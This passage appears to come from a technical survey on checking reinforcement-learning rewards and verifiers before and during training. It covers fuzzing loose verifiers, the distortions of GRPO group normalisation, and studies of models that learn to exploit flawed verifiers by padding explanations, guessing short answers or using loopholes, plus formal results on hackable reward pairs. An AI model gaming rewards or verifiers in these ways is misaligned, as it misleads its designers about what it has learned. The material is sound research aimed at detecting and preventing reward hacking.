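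The person can also rank mixtures of outcomes. In the paper's driving example, the reward is higher for a car that crashes on one drive in ten than for a parked one. If a person prefers the parked car but agrees with the reward on the other five comparisons, the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the two sides of each comparison have the same mix of starting states.

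In the paper's study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water. They picked the reward that led to better-performing agents 65% of the time when they saw only the two rewards. That rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well.

The participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but came from the task's own performance measure. The study therefore shows that a correct ranking helps people choose a reward, but not that an expert would produce a correct ranking. In this grid world, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated closely with those based on 1,200. A more varied task may need more than 12.

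### Generated inputs

In the third stage, a program searches for faults the designer did not anticipate. For the robot, it can generate random sequences of moves and check whether any failed run has a higher return than some delivery. Any such run is a counterexample to dominance, and the designer can add it to the reference table.

A search that finds no counterexample may still have missed a rare one, as with the random pairs used to test monotonicity. The program can improve the search by keeping the failures with the highest returns and making small changes to them.

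Software testers call this approach fuzzing. Ray (2026) used it in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* to test verifiers, the programs that decide whether a response earns the task reward. Ray wrote a loose verifier and a strict one for each of three kinds of task. The loose math verifier accepted any response that contained the correct number, even if the final answer was different. For tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, the loose verifier checked only that the required fields were present. The loose code verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text.

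A generator then produced answers with known labels, including many wrong answers that matched these weaknesses, and both verifiers judged each one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted, averaged here over ten runs:

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Loose verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
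| Code | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

Ray put the bugs in deliberately and generated answers to trigger them, so the high rates are not an estimate of how common such faults are. The useful output is the list of answers on which the two verifiers disagree, because each disagreement points to a missing check.

Ray also added the missing checks one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the math rate from 0.83 to 0.23, and comparing numbers more exactly brought it to zero. For tool calls, checking the values in the request had the largest effect, cutting the rate from 0.75 to 0.37. For code, refusing credit for printed text cut the rate from 0.55 to 0.26, and hidden tests eliminated the rest. These figures depend on the order of the checks, because each check can only remove errors that earlier ones missed.

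Guided search quickly concentrated on the weaknesses. In separate tests with new variations of the answers, the loose verifier initially accepted answers that the strict one rejected in 51% to 89% of cases, depending on the task. After one round of keeping those cases and altering them, this share rose to 100% for all three tasks.

Ray then tried some of the cases on three existing open-source programs:

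- math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the expected value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether these are errors depends on whether the task requires the marking.
- A verifier built on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted none of the 60.
- jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them.

Ray presents the SymPy result as a trade-off because that verifier accepted fewer answers than math-verify (40 of 100, compared with 50) and could read fewer (76, compared with 90). But both programs accepted all 40 correct answers, so the stricter one did not reject any correct answers on this set. The jsonschema result shows why a designer should count unreadable inputs separately, since otherwise a verifier that rejects everything looks perfect on a test set with no correct answers.

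Ray acknowledges that the strict verifier is only a stand-in for correctness. Its rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. In this study, the generator supplied the correct labels. A designer without such labels can only compare the verifiers with each other, which will not reveal a mistake that both make.

Ray ran a simple search over a fixed set of math answer templates instead of training a language model on these rewards. The search reached an average reward of 0.97 from the loose verifier, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the chosen answers. This shows that the faults were easy for a search to find, but a language model produces a much wider range of answers.

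### Exhaustive checks of a small model

The last stage checks every run, but in a simplified model of the task. With three choices on each of 50 steps, the robot has about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences of moves, too many to list. But the rewards depend only on the number of steps used, the number of different checkpoints visited and whether the robot is inside a checkpoint, so the model can treat sequences that match on all three as the same. This gives 51 × 5 × 2 = 510 combinations, plus the final states for a delivery, a crash and a timeout.

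A program can then work backwards from the end of the episode. Let H(s) be the highest return that a run can still collect from state s if it ends in failure. Then

$$H(s) = \max_{s'} \big[\, r(s, s') + \gamma\, H(s') \,\big]$$

where the maximum covers every state s′ that the robot can reach in one step. The program sets H to 0 after a failure and to −∞ after a delivery, which excludes successful runs. A similar calculation with a minimum gives the lowest return of any success. Comparing the two values at the start settles dominance for every run in the model.

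Whether the result applies to the real robot depends on what the model leaves out. The 510 combinations ignore the distances between checkpoints, so the model may allow routes that are impossible in the building. As with worst-case arithmetic, a pass in the model still holds in the building, but a failure may come from an impossible route. If the model omits something the robot can do, such as dropping the parcel, a pass does not show that the reward is sound when the robot does it.

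Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, in *MOVEMO* (2018), took an early step in this direction with a simulated racing car. They wrote the reward as six state machines with 21 states in all, for goals such as staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h and avoiding damage. They then used Uppaal, a model checker, which tests whether a property holds in every reachable state and shows a counterexample if it doesn't. One of their properties was that a car on a straight road, driving more than 10 km/h below its target speed, must receive a negative speed reward:

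$$\text{AG}\big(\text{straight} \wedge (v_{\text{goal}} - v > 10) \Rightarrow r_{\text{speed}} < 0\big)$$

AG means "in every state of every run". The paper reports that these checks helped correct mistakes in the reward. Its software then turned the checked model into the program that issued the rewards during training, which reduced the risk of a mismatch between the two.

The model checker needs a limited set of values, so Mallozzi and colleagues divided each signal, such as speed or position, into steps. The check would miss a fault that occurs only between two steps. The two properties they print concern rewards at a single moment, whereas dominance compares whole trajectories.

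Their other printed property may test nothing. It requires a positive total reward when the car is central and undamaged, its "speederror" is below 10, and its speed is more than 10 km/h below the target. The paper does not define "speederror". If it means the distance from the target speed, no state can meet both speed conditions, so the property holds for any reward. A designer can guard against this by first using the model checker to find a state that meets the conditions.

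With no other cars on the track, the trained car completed 20 laps after an average of 146 episodes, compared with 303 with a reward from earlier work. But the two rewards had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of checking.

### When to run the checks again

A pass applies only to the settings that the designer tested. A change to any one of them can break the repaired robot reward:

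| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight: the checkpoint bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | Visiting all four checkpoints and crashing on step 9 returns −0.29, more than parking (−0.50) |
| Time limit: 50 steps become 200 | Crashing at once returns −1.01, more than parking (−2.00) |
| Discount: γ falls from 1 to 0.95 | Four quick checkpoints and no delivery return 0.14, more than a late delivery (−0.06) |
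| Ending rule: a crash no longer ends the episode | A robot that crashes on every step returns −50.50, far below the previous minimum of −1.50 |
| Verifier: the sensor accepts a parcel left one step short | Leaving it there on step 9 returns 1.31, more than the fastest real delivery (1.30) |

The potential-based version also needs retesting. With γ = 0.95, dominance still holds if the shaping code uses the same discount, but the margin falls from 1.00 to 0.08.

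The verifier is the easiest of these to overlook because its code is often separate from the reward's. Updating it can change which runs count as successes without changing any weight, so the arithmetic results stay the same. The designer has to run the new version on labelled examples.

The designer can store the tested settings and the verifier's version with the results, so that no one has to remember them. The training program can then compare its own settings and verifier version with the stored ones, and exit before training if any differ.

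### Replacing the reward with tests

A reward that changes during training would need new checks after every change. This affects the alternative to hand-written rewards that Yu, Wu and Ke propose in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*. In their method, the designer writes tests that judge whole trajectories, and the software learns a reward from the results.

Pass-fail tests define the goal, and indicative tests give numbers that guide learning. For the delivery robot, the pass-fail tests could be "the parcel arrived" and "the robot did not crash", while the indicative tests could measure the steps used and the checkpoints visited. If there are m pass-fail tests and zᵢ(τ) is 1 when trajectory τ passes test i, the goal is a policy for which

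$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\tau)\Big] = m$$

Since no trajectory can pass more than m tests, this requires the policy to pass all of them essentially every time.

The software compares pairs of trajectories, giving the pass-fail results priority over the indicative ones. A neural network learns from these comparisons to turn the indicative results into a return, and a second learned function divides that return among the steps as rewards. Yu and colleagues prove that training moves the policy no further from the goal if trajectories closer to passing every test never have lower returns. Nobody can measure that closeness in advance, so the comparisons use rules of thumb, such as treating a trajectory that passes more tests as closer. Yu and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards on a standard set of simulated control tasks.

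This approach keeps the goal separate from the guidance, unlike many of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. But the learned reward has no fixed weights to check before training, and an ordinary neural network does not guarantee monotonicity. At that stage, the designer can only check that the tests give the right results on reference trajectories. The designer can check dominance, monotonicity and boundedness only after the network has learned a return, and has to repeat those checks as the return changes.

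## What training does to a reward that has passed

The checks so far test the numbers a reward program produces. Many training programs rescale those numbers before learning from them, and the rescaling can remove a margin the designer chose. This happens most clearly in group-normalised training, a common way to train language models on tasks with a verifier.

### How group normalisation works

The best-known version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Each update has four steps:

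1. The current policy makes several attempts at the same problem, anywhere from 4 to 64 in the studies below.
2. The reward program gives each attempt a total reward.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each total.
4. The trainer divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread.

The result is called the attempt's advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write it as

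$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose we train the delivery robot this way, eight attempts at a time, with the repaired reward:

| Four attempts | The other four | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
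| Delivery in 10 steps | Delivery in 11 steps | 1.30 and 1.29 | +1 and −1 |
| Delivery in 10 steps | Four checkpoints, no delivery | 1.30 and −0.10 | +1 and −1 |
| Four checkpoints, no delivery | Parked | −0.10 and −0.50 | +1 and −1 |
| Parked | Crash on the first step | −0.50 and −1.01 | +1 and −1 |
| Parked | Parked | −0.50 and −0.50 | 0 and 0 |

The two rewards differ by 0.01 in the first row and by 1.40 in the second, but the advantages are identical. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation differently and get ±0.94, again in all of the first four rows.) When a group contains only two different rewards, the trainer keeps their order and discards the size of the difference. With three or more, it also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, but not their absolute sizes.

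Therefore, neither the repaired reward's passing margin of 1.0 nor the zero point provided by a neutral baseline has a fixed effect on the update. For example, a parked robot gets an advantage of +1 when compared with four crashes and −1 when compared with four deliveries.

The third row matters most early in training. In a group with no deliveries, the tour gets the same +1 that a delivery gets in the second row, even though a designer might have accepted the tour's false gain of 0.40 as small compared with the reward for a delivery.

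With the potential-based version and no discount, the tour and parking both return −0.50, so both advantages are 0. The shaping total is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the average removes it. This kind of shaping therefore neither harms nor helps training that compares whole attempts.

The size of an advantage also depends on how rare the outcome is. If one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. They would be the same if the reward were 0.001 or 1,000 instead of 1. So if all eight attempts fail but the verifier wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

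A mistake in one answer's reward changes the other answers' advantages, because it shifts the group's average and spread. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, had the same grader score fixed groups of answers twice. The differences between the two scorings produced correlated shifts across the whole group, not separate errors in individual answers.

### Successes with negative advantages

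Under dominance, every success scores above every failure, but a success can still score below the group's average. Suppose six robots deliver in 10 steps, one delivers on the last step, and one tours the checkpoints without delivering. The rewards are 1.30 for each fast delivery, 0.90 for the slow one and −0.10 for the failure, and the average is 1.075. The corresponding advantages are +0.49, −0.38 and −2.54, so the update makes the slow delivery less likely.

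*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the correct attempts average less than the whole group, at least one of them must have a negative advantage. It also claims the converse, that a correct attempt can have a negative advantage only if the correct attempts average less than the group. The robots are a counterexample, since the seven deliveries average 1.24, which is not below the group's average, yet at least one has a negative advantage. Under dominance, successes always average more than a group that includes failures, so a designer who relied on the converse would wrongly conclude that dominance prevents successes from having negative advantages.

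A negative advantage for a success isn't always a fault. Here it moves the robot from slow deliveries towards fast ones, which is the purpose of the step penalty. It does harm when it makes a success less likely for the sake of a side reward that matters less to the designer.

Yan and colleagues trained a language model to write mathematical proofs that a program can verify. Their combined reward gave +1 for a correct proof and −1 for an incorrect one, plus two terms for brevity and lack of repetition, each between −1 and 1. They compared it with a reward for correctness alone, and with a remedy in which the verifier sets the sign of the advantage and the side terms set only its size:

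| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 60 solved | 25 solved |
| Correctness only | 84.8% | 61 solved | 27 solved |
| Combined reward | 83.2% | 59 solved | 24 solved |
| Verifier sets the sign | 85.3% | 62 solved | 31 solved |

Training on the combined reward gave slightly worse results than no training. But normalisation may not be the cause, because this reward would have failed a dominance check. A correct proof can score as low as −1, and an incorrect one as high as 1. The comparison with the remedy is also inexact, because Yan and colleagues trained each version on the mix of easy and hard problems that suited it best.

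The remedy's guarantee also has gaps. The correct proof with the lowest side rewards in its group and the incorrect proof with the highest can each get an advantage of exactly 0. Once more than a set share of the policy's attempts at a problem succeed, the method returns to ordinary normalisation, under which correct proofs can again have negative advantages.

### Side rewards that outweigh their weight

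The weights in a reward can lose their effect in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They then lowered the weight of the length reward to test whether training would favor correctness over length.

When correctness and length have equal weights, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both earn 1, so the reward fails the dominance check. It passes with a margin of 0.25 at a length weight of 0.75, and with a margin of 0.5 at a weight of 0.5. But on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, these changes moved the share of over-long answers by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

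*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why giving a side term a small weight can fail to limit its effect. If no attempt in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the side term, and dividing by their spread scales those differences up to full size however small the weight is.

This can reverse the preference that the reward expresses. Suppose that a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short answer earns 0.1. The policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem. Four are long, serious attempts, each with a 20% chance of being correct, and four are short guesses that are always wrong. A serious attempt earns 0.18 on average and a guess earns 0.10, so the reward favours serious work. The advantages depend on how many serious attempts succeed:

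| Correct answers among the four serious attempts | Chance | Average advantage of serious attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | −1.00 |
| 1 | 41% | +0.22 |
| 2 | 15% | +0.48 |
| 3 or 4 | 3% | +0.74 |

Averaged over these cases, a serious attempt gets −0.22 and a guess gets +0.22, so training moves the policy towards guessing. Changing the weights to 0.99 and 0.01 only shrinks the figures to −0.15 and +0.15. If the trainer subtracted the average but didn't divide by the spread, serious attempts would get +0.04 with the original weights, and training would favour them.

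Li and colleagues tested the 0.9 and 0.1 weights on two language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The main reward was for correct answers to mathematics problems. The side reward was either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grader. The table gives the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Model and side reward | Correctness only | Weighted sum | Gate |
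|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short answers | 0.481 | 0.202 | 0.453 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.040 | 0.494 |
| 4B, short answers | 0.634 | 0.213 | 0.581 |
| 4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.632 |

The weighted sum failed badly in three of the four settings. The 4B model trained for short answers ended up averaging nine tokens per reply, too few to write out any steps.

This reward had passed comfortably, with a dominance margin of 0.8 and an e/D ratio of about 0.11, nearly as good as the best in the earlier comparison of published rewards. But the trained policies did not score well on it. In a longer test with negative answers, the 1.7B model ended with 2–3% of its answers correct and almost all of its answers negative, for an average reward of about 0.12. A model trained on correctness alone got 31% right, which would earn at least 0.28 on the same weighted sum. Training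 had settled on a policy with less than half the average reward of one the model could learn.

Li and colleagues also study rewards that treat the two terms equally. Their simplified model has one behaviour that reliably earns the side reward and another that earns the main reward less reliably. They prove that GRPO's average update leads to the first behaviour from any starting point. A designer could catch this fault before training, because such a reward scores a failure with the side reward at least as high as a success without it. The result for unequal weights is more worrying because those weights pass the dominance check.

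### Gates, separate scales and no scale

The last column of the table shows Li and colleagues' remedy, which gives the side reward only for correct answers. In their experiments, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If every attempt in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are 0, so the model can't learn to guess from that group. The 4B model's answers were 44% shorter than when only correctness was rewarded, and the share of problems it solved was about five points lower.

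The designer has to decide which reward acts as the gate. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, reasoning that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards unusual behaviour. This method picked the correctness reward in every setting they tested, but they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee a reward matches what the designer wants. The method also assumes that one reward deserves priority.

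Liu and colleagues tested a similar gate, in which the length reward requires a correct answer. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate loosened the length limit but improved accuracy little. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. On four other problem sets, accuracy stayed the same or fell by about a point.

The paper's own method, GDPO, also changes the normalisation. Like MO-GRPO, it normalises each reward separately within the group and adds the results. It then rescales across the whole batch of problems. With two attempts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of about ±0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives ±1.41 in the second case, before the final rescaling, because one attempt was better on both rewards. With GDPO and the gate, accuracy on AIME reached 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers were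 too long.

Separate normalisation has a cost for anyone who relies on a cap. Suppose that four of eight attempts are correct, and one wrong attempt earns a side reward capped at 0.05. With equal weights after normalisation:

| Attempt | From correctness | From the side reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.00 | −0.38 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, with the side reward | −1.00 | +2.65 | +1.65 |
| Wrong, without it | −1.00 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

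The wrong attempt now has the highest advantage, and a cap of 0.0005 would give the same result. The designer has to limit the side reward with a weight applied after normalisation rather than a cap. In this group, any weight below about 0.66 puts the correct attempts first, but the safe weight changes with the mix of attempts. Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO, with equal weights, failed about as badly as a plain sum.

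Another option is to subtract the average without dividing by the spread. Liu and colleagues tried this on a model that had to call software tools in a required format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, GDPO 81%, and the version without division 0%. They attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that removing division weakened the signal for correct format. Division strengthens small differences whether or not they are useful, so when attempts differ only in format, it turns that difference into a full-sized signal, just as it does for a short guess.

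A designer can test for these effects before training by putting the reference trajectories into groups and running the trainer's normalisation on them. Some groups should contain no successes, because in those groups any reward difference between failures has its full effect on the update. A designer who wants to reward partial progress has to accept this effect or choose a different normalisation.

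### Predicting which verifiers a model will exploit

Such a test covers only one update on attempts the designer chose. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a check made before training can predict the result of a whole run, using a task built so that a program can calculate the true reward exactly.

A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision. A language model must explain the decision by citing features. The true reward is high if the model cites the features that mattered and no others, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

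They then made several faulty verifiers and tested each one, before training, on explanations with known citations. Some explanations were accurate, while others were incomplete, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong. They measured two things:

- The selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half.
- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the true reward. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic.

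Ray's fuzzing looked for wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Selection error instead measures whether the verifier ranks answers correctly, and this ranking is closer to what a trainer uses when it compares attempts in a group.

A 4-billion-parameter model then trained for 150 steps on each verifier. It started with a true reward of 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs:

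| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The decision only, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Any set of features sufficient for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact reward, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
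| The same, with 15% errors | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, with 30% errors | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| The exact reward, with some features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

When trained with the verifier that accepted any sufficient set of features, the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, a typical explanation cited eight features when three had determined the decision. After one run, this verifier's reward averaged 0.940 on new examples, while the true reward was 0.667.

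Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The verifier that ignored the reasons had by far the highest error, but the model trained on it ended with a higher score than the models trained on padding or heavy noise. Nearly every attempt had the right decision, so on 137 of the 150 steps the rewards within each group were equal, the advantages were 0, and the model learned nothing.

Arunkumar and colleagues combined these observations in a formula:

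$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of steps on which the attempts had different rewards. The multiplier β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Estimating u needs a short trial run, so the formula can't be applied from the settings alone. The formula was fitted after the first set of runs had finished, so its close fit to those runs was not a prediction.

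The more important test was a second set of runs with different software, two language models and various training settings. The verifier that encouraged padding did damage in all ten runs, and by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. But the damage was far smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.218 before, and none of the explanations tested accounted for the difference.

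Individual predictions also had mixed results. A language model acting as judge gave generous scores at the start of training, so they informally expected the trained model to exploit the judge. The formal test found little error in the judge's rankings, and the trained model ended at 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. The test also classed the verifier with merged features as harmless, but in one run that verifier reduced performance by 0.065, more than their limit of 0.05.

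They also tried real access policies, and the test gave similar readings. The task was so easy that even with the exact reward, the model had nothing to learn from on 85 of 150 steps, and they could not measure any damage. These results suggest that a ranking test can identify a dangerous verifier but cannot predict how much harm it will do.

### Predicting when exploitation begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) keeps the flawed reward fixed and predicts when the model will start to exploit it. The models learned to solve programming problems in environments with a known loophole. The onset of exploitation is the first training step on which at least half of the attempts use the loophole.

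Even with the same starting model, the onset depended heavily on settings outside the reward, such as the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. A model that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset. Testing the reward alone could not have predicted these differences.

The simulator SimHack tracks three probabilities for each problem: that an attempt is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities, including those for related problems. It learns the size of these adjustments from real training runs.

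After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the onset for eight new training plans on a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained each plan ten times to check:

| Method | Typical error in the median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The real runs did worse because the onset varies so much between repetitions that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a better order for the problems, and real training then lasted 96.6% longer before the onset.

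This is more useful for choosing a training plan than for approving a reward. It needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the exploit, so it can't warn about a loophole nobody has found.

### Predicting tampering from a bound

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, made a prediction from the reward's settings alone. The study extends the capped drive reward described earlier, but lets a search program choose the settings. The agent now has four needs, for seeing new views, picking up objects, dropping them and operating doors or boxes, and each need hₖ has its own weight wₖ in the drive:

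$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

As before, each need stays between 0 and 1 and the reward rₜ is whatever amount the drive falls by, so the total for an episode must satisfy

$$V(h_0) - \sum_k \max(w_k, 0) \;\le\; \sum_t r_t \;\le\; V(h_0) - \sum_k \min(w_k, 0)$$

The same limits hold with discounting. In the selected reward, all weights are positive and every need starts at 0.5, so the limits are about −1.92 and 0.64.

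The search took place without any shortcut. Metoyer then planned to add an action that resets every need to 0. An agent that uses it on the first step receives the whole 0.64 at once. Because that reward is positive, Metoyer publicly registered a prediction that learning would collapse.

On DoorKey-8×8, the average success rate over training was 0.829 without the reset action and 0.136 with it, over 20 runs each. The rate with the reset action was lower than that of agents trained on the task reward alone.

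The bound was correct, but it didn't protect the agent because it limited only the total shaping reward, and a single action could collect the maximum. A designer can check for this fault in advance by comparing each term's limit with the most reward that one easy action can earn.

One correct prediction is weak evidence for the rule behind it. The rule uses only the sign of the reward given, so it would predict a collapse for any reward function of this kind with positive weights, and it can't predict how severe the collapse will be. Metoyer's earlier prediction about the effect of a reset penalty was far from the result.

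Choosing a reward by its scores in a few short trials is also risky. In the new study, the three best rewards from the main search method all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when Metoyer tested them on new runs. One likely reason is that the search had picked rewards that were partly lucky in their first trials.

### A correct ordering that did not improve learning

Even a reward that ranks trajectories correctly and has no known exploit may not help an agent learn. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compares nine training signals on planning problems, where an agent must find a series of actions that achieves several subgoals. The intended ordering ranks plans first by how many subgoals they achieve (dominance), then by length, with shorter plans ranked higher (monotonicity).

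They designed one reward to follow that ordering. If o(s) is the number of subgoals achieved in state s, step t earns

$$r_t = o(s_{t+1}) - o(s_t) + \frac{\delta}{t+2} - \frac{\delta}{t+1}$$

where δ is smaller than the value of one subgoal. Over T steps with no discount, the last two terms add up to −δT/(T + 1). A longer plan loses more, but never as much as a subgoal is worth. The ordering still has an exception. The total depends on the last state, while the intended ordering uses the best state reached, so a plan that achieves a subgoal and then undoes it gets no credit for it.

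They trained agents with PPO on nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition. These are the average shares of problems solved by four of the nine:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Subgoals achieved, paid only at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in subgoals at each step | 39.5% |
| Order-preserving reward | 38.9% |

The reward designed to follow the ordering did slightly worse than a plain end-of-plan reward, which doesn't distinguish short plans from long ones. Shuhailo and colleagues suggest that it did worse because many steps in a plan achieve no subgoal. The length term may also be too weak to learn from. With δ = 0.5, for example, the rewards for a 10-step plan and a 100-step plan that achieve the same subgoals differ by only 0.04.

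The share of problems solved is also an incomplete test of this reward, because it doesn't measure plan length. Potential-based shaping solved the most problems but often produced much longer plans. Each result comes from only three runs with one learning algorithm, and the paper limits its conclusions to that setting.

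## Why passing every check does not show that the reward is right

A reward can rank every run as its designer intended and still favour the wrong behaviour, because the reward code uses measurements of an outcome, and those measurements can differ from the outcome.

Suppose that the delivery robot has a barcode scanner, and the reward code records a delivery when the scanner reads the parcel's label. The designer expects the robot to scan each parcel at the recipient's door. This version has no checkpoint bonuses, and it adds 0.50 at the start of every episode so that a parked robot returns 0:

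| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Start of the episode | +0.50 |
| Each step | −0.01 |
| Crash | −1.00 |
| Parcel scanned | +1.00 |

An episode ends with a scan, a crash or the 50th step, and there is no discount. This reward passes all four checks:

- Parity: a parked robot returns 0, as does every other run that times out, and a crash returns at most −0.51.
- Dominance: the slowest recorded delivery returns 1.00, and the best failure returns 0.
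- Monotonicity: a faster delivery never returns less than a slower one, and a crash never raises the return.
- Boundedness: every return lies between −1.00 and 1.49.

However, the scanner can also read the label in the loading bay. A robot that scans the parcel there on its first step gets a return of 1.49, while the fastest real delivery gets 1.40, so the best policy for this reward never leaves the bay.

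The checks miss this because they test the reward only against the measurements it uses. If two runs produce the same measurements, the code gives them the same return, so no test of the code can tell them apart. The designer's reference trajectories don't help either if, in those trajectories, "scanned" is true exactly when the parcel arrives.

Adding a run with a scan in the bay would reveal the fault, but the designer has to think of that run and judge it by something other than the scanner. A sensor at the recipient's door would fix this problem but not others. For example, if the robot breaks the parcel on the way, the reward doesn't change, because nothing in it measures damage. A monotonicity test would miss this too, because it can't vary a quantity that the reward leaves out.

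### Hackable pairs of rewards

Researchers call a reward that stands in for what the designer wants a proxy, and the reward that would measure it perfectly the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when raising a policy's score on the proxy can lower its score on the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ comes out in opposite orders:

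$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a reversal.

Their main result depends on visit counts. The visit count of an action in a state is the average number of times that a policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted:

$$N_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big]$$

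Here **1** equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. A policy's average return is then a weighted sum of its visit counts, with the rewards as weights:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, N_\pi(s,a)$$

For example, a robot that averages 0.6 scans, 0.1 crashes and 30 steps per episode has an average return of 0.50 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The average return is linear in these counts, so doubling the number of crashes doubles the total crash penalty.

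Even a small error in the weights can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a robot has time for one errand, to the north office or the south office, and both are worth 1. The proxy gives 1 for the north office but 0.9 for the south.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| North on half of days, otherwise parked | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| South on 55% of days, otherwise parked | 0.55 | 0.495 |

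The proxy ranks these policies in the wrong order. Raising its weight for the south office to 0.999 would only shrink the range of policies it misorders.

In the general argument, a policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point. All policies with the same average return under one reward then lie on a flat surface, and a second reward has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces differ, some nearby points lie above one and below the other, and a small change in the action probabilities can reach them, so the rewards are hackable. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards either rise in the same direction and rank all policies alike, or rise in opposite directions and are hackable.

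Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. A reward that gives every policy the same return ranks none above another, so it can't reverse the other reward's ranking.

Potential-based shaping meets this condition with respect to the task reward because it keeps all policies in the same order. Dominance does not meet it, since the less reliable robot outscored a more reliable one. No margin is wide enough to change that unless the reward ranks policies exactly by their success rates.

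Skalse and colleagues also considered whether it helps to look only at policies that score close to the best on a reward, or only at policies that are nearly deterministic. Neither restriction helps, because each set still contains policies that can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

### The cleaning robot

Their own example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. One proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, and another rewards only the attic:

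| What the robot cleans | True reward | Attic and bedroom proxy | Attic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
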